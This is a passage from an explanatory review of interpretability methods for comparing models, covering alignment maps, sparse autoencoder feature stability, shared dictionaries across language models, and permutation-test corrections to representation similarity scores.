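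Xu's study meets some of these conditions. He used the same sentences in all three models and included both orders of the names, but he tested only one sentence form and one training run of each model. Pythia might rely on different heads if the sentence were passive. Sun and Toneva's test compares the distance between two models with the distance between variants of a single model. But those variants differ only in components outside the circuit, so they don't show how much the mechanism itself varies with the kind of sentence or the random seed.

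### When any algorithm fits any network

Researchers can try to show that two models follow the same algorithm instead of comparing their circuits. They write the algorithm down, then look for its variables in each model's internal activity. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that this can succeed for almost any algorithm and any network.

A simple algorithm for the John-and-Mary task has one internal variable, which is "first" if the person giving the drink was mentioned first and "second" otherwise. The algorithm outputs the other person's name. In "John and Mary … John gave the drink to", the variable is "first" and the output is "Mary". If we replace that value with "second", taken from a sentence in which the second person gives the drink, the output becomes "John".

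To test whether a network follows this algorithm, researchers look for where it stores the variable. They train an alignment map, a reversible function that converts a layer's activity into numbers, some of which are supposed to hold the variable. They copy those numbers from one sentence's run into another's, convert the result back into layer activity, and let the network finish. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these swaps after which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm does when its variable is swapped in the same way.

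The result depends on how flexible the map is. The simplest kind only selects neurons, and a linear map can also rotate the activity, so that a variable may be spread over many neurons. A non-linear map, which is itself a neural network, can rearrange the activity in almost any way. Sutter and colleagues prove that if there is no limit on the map, one can always be found that gives a perfect match, provided that:

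- the possible inputs can be listed, as texts can
- no two inputs produce the same activity in any layer
- every layer has some pattern of activity that leads to each possible answer
- the network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order
- the network solves the task.

A flexible map can carry out the algorithm itself. Since each input produces a unique pattern of activity, the map can in principle identify the input from the pattern and calculate the variable. After the swap, it can output a pattern that makes the remaining layers produce the required answer. The match then shows what the map can compute and gives no evidence of how the network solves the task.

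In practice, the method also worked on networks that couldn't solve the task. Sutter and colleagues tested small networks on a task with four inputs. The network must decide whether the first two are equal and whether the last two are equal, and then whether those two answers agree. With the most complex map, they reached over 80% accuracy on untrained networks. For the John-and-Mary algorithm, they reached 100% on untrained Pythia models. Finding such a map for both GPT-2 and Pythia therefore wouldn't show that they follow the same algorithm, since untrained models can pass the same test.

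Flexible maps can also hide real differences. On the four-input task, linear maps worked much worse in the third layer than in the earlier ones, which seemed to show where the trained network kept its intermediate results. The non-linear map worked almost equally well in all layers.

### Many explanations of one small network

Even with a limited kind of map, several explanations may fit the same network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough that they could check every possibility. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computed "exclusive or", which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. It contained 85 circuits that could each do the task perfectly alone. An average of about 536 combinations of logic gates were consistent with each circuit, which makes more than 45,000 explanations in total.

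The other approach, starting from an algorithm, also failed to single out one explanation. Méloux and colleagues tried just two algorithms for "exclusive or", and both matched the network perfectly, in 159 different ways altogether. The problem grew with network size. As they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found by starting from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000.

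This undermines claims that two networks use different mechanisms as well as claims that they use the same one. If each network has thousands of valid explanations, some probably match and others certainly don't, so the verdict depends on which ones the researchers happened to find. This may also be why two teams could give contradictory explanations of one network that combines shuffles.

Sun and Toneva respond by comparing sets of implementations instead of single circuits, so the result doesn't depend on which circuit someone found first. But the sets still depend on which changes to a model count as preserving its mechanism. If every alignment were allowed, any circuit could implement any interpretation, and all models would be equivalent.

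### Restrictions and controls

The most common restriction is to allow only linear maps, as Sun and Toneva do when they compare representations. This made the results much more believable in Sutter and colleagues' experiments. Pythia-410M began to learn the John-and-Mary task after about 3,000 training steps. The most complex map matched the model to the algorithm almost perfectly from the start of training, whereas the linear map did well only once the model could do the task.

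A linear map is appropriate only if the network stores the variable linearly, and some networks store some information in other ways. A linear map could then miss a mechanism that two models share. Linear maps also sometimes had higher interchange accuracy than the model's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that the maps had partly learned the task themselves.

Another safeguard is to test the map on new material, because a map that is supposed to reveal a general mechanism should work for names it wasn't trained on. When Sutter and colleagues trained a non-linear map on sentences with some names and tested it on sentences with others, it did badly. It had apparently learned facts about particular names, not where the model stores the order of the people.

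Researchers can also repeat the procedure on an untrained network of the same design. If the map matches the trained model 95% of the time and the untrained one 90% of the time, the 95% is poor evidence. In a comparison of two models, each should clearly beat its untrained version under the same kind of map. A related control, developed for simpler tools that read information out of networks, measures how well the map can memorise arbitrary answers. Other researchers report accuracy at several levels of map complexity, so readers can see how much of a match depends on the map.

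These controls make false matches less likely. Researchers also need to know that their method can detect a difference, which requires testing it on models with known mechanisms, such as the six hand-built solutions or the transformers trained to follow two rules. Otherwise, finding no difference may only mean that the method is insensitive.

None of this guarantees a single explanation. Méloux and colleagues considered choosing the simplest circuit, but in their experiments this did not narrow the choice to one, and an extra neuron is a weak reason to reject an entirely different explanation. They suggest requiring researchers to justify every component they leave out, and testing an explanation in several independent ways. Training a network on several tasks at once also reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. Large language models do many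 tasks, so they may also have fewer explanations, but nobody can list all their circuits to check.

Méloux and colleagues also consider no longer requiring a single explanation, and asking only that explanations help people predict and control a model. This suggests a test for two models, similar to the one for held-out models, in which researchers use the explanation of one model to predict how an intervention will affect the other, then carry out the intervention. Removing the previous-token heads ruins Pythia 1B's performance on the John-and-Mary task, which would have led researchers to predict the same for OLMo 1B, but OLMo's accuracy rose by six points.

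## Comparing features and representations without counting chance agreement

Finding a circuit takes a lot of work even in one model, so it would help if different networks contained the same parts. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed the universality hypothesis, which holds that similar features and circuits form in different models and on different tasks. Only if this is largely true could researchers build a periodic table of features, which would spare them from studying each new model from scratch.

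The evidence in 2020 was anecdotal, as Olah and colleagues acknowledged. They had found detectors for curves, and for borders between finely and coarsely patterned areas, in several image classifiers, including some trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet. They also warned that two different features can be active on the same inputs. A fur detector and a detector for the shape of a dog's body would both respond to most photographs of dogs. Telling them apart would take an unusual picture, such as one of a fur coat.

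### Neurons that recur across random seeds

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, tested the hypothesis on single neurons under the most favourable conditions, using five models with the same design and training data that differed only in their random seed. They ran the models on 100 million tokens and, for each neuron in one model, looked for the neuron in another whose activity correlated with it most strongly.

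The medium-sized GPT-2 has 98,304 of these neurons, and the best of so many candidates will correlate somewhat with almost anything. Gurnee and colleagues therefore repeated the search with random mixtures of the second model's neurons, which carry much the same information but don't correspond to single neurons. For each neuron, they subtracted the best correlation with a mixture from the best correlation with a real neuron, and averaged the difference over the other four models. If the best correlations average 0.8 with real neurons and 0.2 with mixtures, the neuron's "excess correlation" is 0.6.

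"Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models" called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5, while noting that there is no principled threshold. Only 1,253 neurons (1.3%) in GPT-2 medium passed. The share was about the same in Pythia-160M and 4.2% in GPT-2 small. Universal neurons usually had a recognisable function. Some respond to a particular letter, one responds when the previous token contains a comma, and another makes the model less likely to predict a year as the next token.

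These few neurons seem to matter. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed five GPT-2 models through training and found that over 80% of universal neurons were still universal at later checkpoints, and that disabling them made the models' predictions significantly worse. The models could also have much in common even though few of their neurons are universal, because two models can contain the same information but spread it over their neurons differently.

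### Why two dictionaries of features disagree

Most neurons respond to several unrelated things, so many researchers now compare features from sparse autoencoders instead. A sparse autoencoder has two parts. The encoder turns a layer's activity, a list of perhaps 2,000 numbers, into a much longer list of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activity by adding up the active features:

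rebuilt activity = b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + a_L d_L.

Here aᵢ is the strength of feature i, dᵢ is its direction, L is the number of features and b is a constant. Training makes the rebuilt activity as close as possible to the original while keeping most strengths at zero, often with a "TopK" rule that keeps only the k strongest features. Researchers call the resulting set of features a dictionary, and label each feature by reading the text that activates it most.

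Feature 411 in one dictionary has no built-in connection with feature 411 in another, and attention head numbers don't correspond across models either. Researchers usually pair features after training by finding those that are active on the same text. If both dictionaries describe the same model, researchers can also compare the features' directions.

Even then, many features have no match. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained dictionaries on the same model and data, changing only the random seed. In a dictionary of 131,000 features for one layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% also appeared with other seeds. TopK dictionaries depended more on the seed than an older type did. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up a model's activity, but not a complete list of the features the model uses.

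As with circuits, a difference between two models is therefore meaningful only if it is larger than the differences found within one model. If two dictionaries of the same model share only 30% of their features, a 30% overlap between dictionaries of two different models is no evidence that the models differ.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) gives a more reassuring account of the features that don't recur. It estimates how likely each feature is to reappear in a newly trained dictionary. The stable features accounted for most of the dictionary's ability to reconstruct a model's activity and preserve its predictions. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface details of the text. As a group, though, they occupied much the same few dimensions each time, much as two surveyors can map the same field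 with differently angled axes and get different coordinates.

The amount of training data matters too. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared dictionaries trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with reference dictionaries trained on 500 million. The small ones were often almost as good at rebuilding the activity, but they contained different features. To measure this, Ghosh and colleagues matched features one to one, once by their encoder directions and once by their decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if both matchings chose the same partner and both cosine similarities exceeded 0.7 (cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones). For one type of dictionary of Gemma-2-2B, the results were:

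| Training tokens | Both matchings agree | Shared feature |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |

The middle column shows how easily one could overstate the agreement. One-to-one matching gives every feature a partner, even a poor one. In one example with moderate similarity, it paired a feature for medical words such as "cancer" with one for mathematical expressions and code. Partners had nearly the same description only at high similarity, as with two features for comparatives such as those before "than".

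Even the last column may overstate the agreement. In two of the three examples from Ghosh and colleagues, the matched features have the same index in both dictionaries (2782 in one example and 1507 in the other). With tens of thousands of features, this would be very unlikely unless both dictionaries had started from the same random parameters. Some of the agreement could then be left over from the start of training, in which case dictionaries with different seeds would agree less.

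*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends also checking whether two matched features have the same effect on the model's output. In DINOv2, an image model, the share of matched pairs that passed this test rose from layer 6 to layer 11. A study could report this share next to the share of pairs with similar directions.

### One dictionary for several models

Researchers can avoid matching by training one dictionary for several models. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) did this for four models with about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen3, Llama-3.2, OLMo-2 and Gemma-3 families. These models split text into tokens differently, so the team first cut each text into pieces that end at a token boundary in all four. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but feature i is meant to be the same feature in every model.

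For each piece of text, each of the four encoders produces a list of feature strengths. The program scales the lists to the same overall size so that no model dominates, then adds them up and keeps the 128 strongest features. Each decoder has to rebuild its own model's activity from that model's feature strengths and, separately, from those of the other models. In half of the training steps, the program selects the features using only one randomly chosen model's list, because someone who later uses the dictionary may have only one model to study.

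The shared dictionary explained 96.6% as much variation in the models' activity as separate dictionaries did. About 59 of the 128 features selected separately for each model were common to all four. For a typical feature, the strengths in two models correlated at 0.785, 1.8 times the correlation for separate dictionaries matched afterwards.

Some of this agreement comes from training, which rewards the encoders for selecting the same features. Such agreement can be misleading, as an older method called SPARC shows. When the four models selected features jointly, SPARC's features correlated more strongly than SharedSAE's. But when each model selected features alone, SPARC's correlated less strongly than SharedSAE's, and the share of Gemma's activity that SPARC explained fell from 63% to 25%.

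The evidence from feature descriptions is more convincing because training did not directly reward a shared meaning. Descriptions that clearly fitted a feature in at least one model scored an average of 0.85 out of 1 for clarity across all four. However, only about one in ten combinations of feature and model had a clear description. Separate dictionaries did no better, but the result is still far from a periodic table of features. The dictionary also contains two features for the word "United", so the number of features overstates the number of concepts.

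Ognev and colleagues then froze the dictionary and attached new models by training only an encoder and a decoder for each. Tencent's Hunyuan-1.8B, which came out after they had trained the dictionary, did as well with it as with a dictionary of its own. So did Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a further-trained version of one of the original models. Reusing the dictionary saves work, as the universality hypothesis would predict, but all these models are small and the dictionary covers only one layer of each, about 85% of the way through.

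Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, built a shared space where several tools, including a dictionary, can work. They trained it on four models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters. An encoder translates each model's activity, taken halfway through its layers, into a common list of 3,072 numbers, and a decoder translates it back. Training rewards accurate translation between models and puts the same text in nearly the same place, whichever model processed it. They later added a fifth model, OLMo-2-7B, without changing the space.

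Kim and colleagues trained one dictionary of 32,768 features on this space, with 32 features active at a time. They measured the overlap between two models by dividing the number of features active in both by the number active in at least one. The overlap was between 0.59 and 0.61, so about 24 of the 32 active features were the same. It was no lower for OLMo, which was not used to train the dictionary.

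Kim and colleagues compare this with an overlap of about 0.001 for random sets of features. That baseline is too low if some features are active much more often than others. If eight of the 32 were active on every text, two unrelated texts would have an overlap of at least 8/56, or 0.14. A fairer baseline would be the overlap between the features that one model activates for one text and those that another model activates for a different text. We should also expect a high overlap after training the encoders to put the same text in the same place. It shows that the encoders succeeded, but not that the models had the same features before the encoders translated them.

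The method also failed for five of the nine candidate models. Before training, Kim and colleagues checked whether a linear map could translate each candidate's activity into Llama's well enough to pick out the right text from 4,096. The map picked correctly for about 99% of texts with four candidates, but for only 0.1% to 4.7% with the other five (Phi-3.5-mini, Gemma-3-4B, Mistral-7B, Yi-1.5-6B and Apertus-8B), so the team left those out. Guessing would be correct for 0.02% of texts, so even these five models seem to have something in common with Llama.

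The Universal Activation Bus interface is "universal" only for models that had already passed a similarity test. The reasons for the failures are unclear. SharedSAE worked with a smaller Gemma-3 model, but at a different depth and with a different method, so the obstacle may be the linear map rather than Gemma.

### Why unrelated models score above zero

Researchers can also compare whole representations without dividing them into features. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which says that as networks become more capable, their representations become more alike, even when some process images and others process text. They suggest this happens because the networks all approach the same statistical model of reality.

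A vision model and a language model have no common coordinates, so researchers compare how the two models arrange matching inputs, such as photographs and their captions. If the vision model represents two photographs similarly, we can check whether the language model also represents their captions similarly.

One way to score how similarly two models arrange the same items is by shared nearest neighbours. For each item, we list the k items closest to it in each model and calculate the share that appears in both lists. Another common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), uses the sizes of the similarities between all pairs of items. Both measures give a score of 1 if the two arrangements match perfectly. Huh and colleagues found that more capable language models scored higher when compared with vision models.

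Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that larger models can score higher without being any more alike. One reason is their width, the number of values in a layer's activity. Suppose two models produce pure noise, with d₁ and d₂ independent values that each have a variance of 1. The true covariance between any value in one model and any value in the other is zero, but in a sample it will usually be a little above or below. CKA squares these covariances, so they can't cancel out, and on average the squares add up to

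d₁d₂ / (n − 1).

A wider model has more values, so it has more of these accidental covariances. CKA also divides by a term for each model's own variation. With n inputs, two noise models of the same width d then score roughly d/(n + d). For 1,024 inputs, that is 0.5 at a width of 1,024 and 0.8 at a width of 4,096. In real models, many values vary together, which lowers the chance score, but the score still depends on the width. Using more inputs also lowers the chance score. With 100,000 inputs, the wider noise models would score only 0.04.

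Counting shared nearest neighbours largely avoids this problem. Each of the n items has n − 1 possible neighbours, so if two models are unrelated, each of an item's k nearest neighbours in one model has a k/(n − 1) chance of being among its k nearest neighbours in the other. With k = 10 and n = 1,001, the score expected by chance is 0.01, however wide the models are.

Depth also raises chance scores. Researchers often don't know which layers of two models correspond, so they compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 12-layer models give 144 pairs of layers, while two 48-layer models give 2,304, and the highest of 2,304 chance scores tends to be higher than the highest of 144. Gröger and colleagues show that the highest score's excess over a typical chance score grows at most in proportion to the square root of the logarithm of the number of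 pairs, so here the upper limit on that excess rises by about a quarter. The increase is modest, but deeper models are usually wider too, so both effects raise large models' scores.

### Shuffling the captions

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects with a permutation test, which measures how high a score the same two models get when their inputs don't match:

1. Pair each photograph with its own caption and calculate the final score, such as the highest CKA over all pairs of layers.
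2. Shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to the photographs, using the same shuffle in every layer.
3. Calculate the final score again, including the search for the best pair of layers.
4. Repeat the last two steps with new shuffles, for example 200 times.
5. Sort all 201 scores, including the real one, from lowest to highest. For a false-alarm rate of 5%, the threshold τ is the 191st.
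6. Convert the real score s into max((s − τ)/(1 − τ), 0).

If τ is 0.5, a real score of 0.6 becomes 0.2, a real score of 0.45 becomes zero, and a perfect score stays at 1. Shuffling doesn't change the models' width or depth, or the number of inputs, so any increase they cause in the real score also appears in the shuffled scores. It is essential to search for the best pair of layers again after every shuffle, because when Gröger and colleagues corrected each pair separately and then took the highest result, deeper noise models still scored higher.

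Gröger and colleagues applied the test to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, using 1,024 images with text. The correction lowered the correlation between a language model's capability and its CKA score from 0.86 to 0.45, and the corrected scores no longer rose systematically with model size. For shared nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85, although the distances between neighbours did not match. More capable models therefore agree more about which items are close to each other, but there is little evidence that their representations become more alike overall. Gröger and colleagues call this narrower claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

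The test assumes that, if the models were unrelated, any caption would be equally likely to be paired with any photograph. If the data contain ten photographs of each of a hundred fish, researchers have to restrict the shuffles to preserve these groups. Passing the test shows only that the match between inputs matters. Two untrained language models given the same sentences would probably pass, because sentences that share words produce similar activity in almost any network. A comparison of two trained models therefore needs a second baseline from untrained ones, as do the alignment maps, since researchers can use them to find an algorithm even in an untrained network.

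### Which differences count

In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) accept the correction but not the conclusion that only local structure converges. Unlike CKA, shared nearest neighbours capture only local structure and ignore the size of the distances. To separate these two differences, they added a measure that covers the whole arrangement but also ignores the size of the distances. For each model, they connected all n items with the shortest possible network of n − 1 links, called a minimum spanning tree, and then counted the links that two models' trees had in common. After the permutation test, this score also generally rose with the models' capability.

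They then required the lengths of the shared links to agree as well, giving each link a weight of

exp(−|log(length in model 1 / length in model 2)| / τ),

after putting both models' distances on a common scale. Here τ sets how strict the comparison is. If the lengths differ by 10%, a link counts for 0.91 with τ = 1, but for less than 0.0001 with τ = 0.01. As they made τ smaller, the scores fell and the advantage of capable models shrank, both for neighbours and for trees. You and colleagues conclude that models come to agree about which items are related, near and far, but much less about the distances.

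The spanning tree is less global than this suggests. It always includes the link between each item and its nearest neighbour, and there are at least n/2 such links, so they make up at least half the tree. Two models that agreed only about nearest neighbours would still score fairly high. The result is good evidence that distances are the weak point, but weaker evidence that the models agree about how distant groups are connected.

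Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that nobody can say whether representations converge without first saying which representations count as the same. If we rotate a map, the towns are still in the same places relative to each other. Enlarging it changes the distances but not the angles, and stretching it in one direction changes both. Measures of similarity differ in which of these changes they ignore:

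| Changes that don't affect the score | Measures |
| --- | --- |
| Shifting, rotating, enlarging and stretching | Canonical correlation |
| Shifting, rotating and enlarging | CKA, shared nearest neighbours |
| Shifting and rotating | Procrustes distance (the mismatch that remains after the best rotation) |

A measure that ignores stretching can make convergence trivial, because it normally can't distinguish any two models that are at least as wide as the number of inputs. If a measure depends on exact distances, convergence can be impossible, since those distances will rarely match across models with different widths and training objectives. Knowing which changes a measure ignores isn't enough to interpret it. CKA and shared nearest neighbours are in the same row of the table, but only one of them kept its trend after the permutation test.

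A comparison of two Gemma-2 models shows how much the choice of measure can matter. In *Semantic Convergence*, Son, Rathore and colleagues (2025) matched the features of a 2-billion-parameter and a 9-billion-parameter model by their activity, then scored the matched features with two measures. The highest score was 0.73 with a version of canonical correlation, but 0.22 with a measure that compares the distances between features. Randomly paired features scored no more than 0.034 on the first measure, so chance doesn't explain the match. Son and colleagues call the two models' features "strongly aligned", but whether they are depends on whether the claim includes the distances between features.

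Some differences between representations don't affect what a model does. An attention head multiplies each value in one list, the query, by the corresponding value in another, the key, and adds up the products. If we double the first value in every query and halve the first value in every key, the sums stay the same, and so do the model's outputs, but the angles between the keys change. A common type of attention that also encodes word positions allows some such changes, but fewer. Yao and colleagues conclude that angles between keys are properties of a particular set of parameters, not of the function that the model computes. A researcher who found different angles in two models could not infer that the models work differently.

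### The same feature, used differently

Two models can also represent a property in the same way but use it differently. In SharedSAE, scores for how clearly a description fitted a feature correlated at about 0.9 between models, but scores for how the feature relates to a model's input and output correlated at only 0.52 and 0.48. Ognev and colleagues call this partial functional alignment. Strengthening the same feature pushed all the models towards the same concept, even though their computations with it partly differed.

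Kim and colleagues tested the difference more directly by combining the lower half of one model with the upper half of another. They translated the first model's activity for the last token of a text and inserted it into the second model, which then predicted the next token. This prediction matched the one the second model made on its own in 72% to 88% of cases, but it matched the first model's only about as often as the two unmodified models agreed with each other. When they inserted activity from Llama into Qwen, the combined model identified itself as Qwen. The second model had processed the rest of the text itself, which must have helped it. But the result fits the idea that the translated activity carries information about the text, while the upper layers determine how the model uses it.

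In *What, Where, and How* (2026), Wilam compared two models that write code, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. For each of 58 Python constructs, such as the "for" loop, Wilam looked for neurons that were active whenever the construct appeared, then removed those that were also active when the keyword appeared elsewhere, for instance in a comment. Constructs with a larger share of such neurons in one model tended to have a larger share in the other. The rank correlation was 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for 57 constructs in Rust. But the share peaked in layers 17 to 19 in Qwen and in layers 6 and 7 in DeepSeek.

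A correlation this strong is very unlikely to arise by chance, but the models may agree partly because they received the same prompts. Wilam found that the share depends heavily on how ambiguous the keyword is, and "for" is equally ambiguous in both models' prompts. Someone who learns from Qwen that loops have dedicated neurons can expect to find such neurons in DeepSeek, but the strongest signal is at a different depth, so they would miss it by looking in the same layers.

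For the tench classifier, a shared feature would be even less informative. Suppose two classifiers both have a feature that responds to fingers, but it raises the score for "tench" in one and for "mitten" in the other. The features would match perfectly, and no number of shuffles would show the match to be chance, but the explanation that fingers lead to the label "tench" would be true of only one classifier. To find this out, researchers have to remove the feature from each classifier and compare how the labels change.
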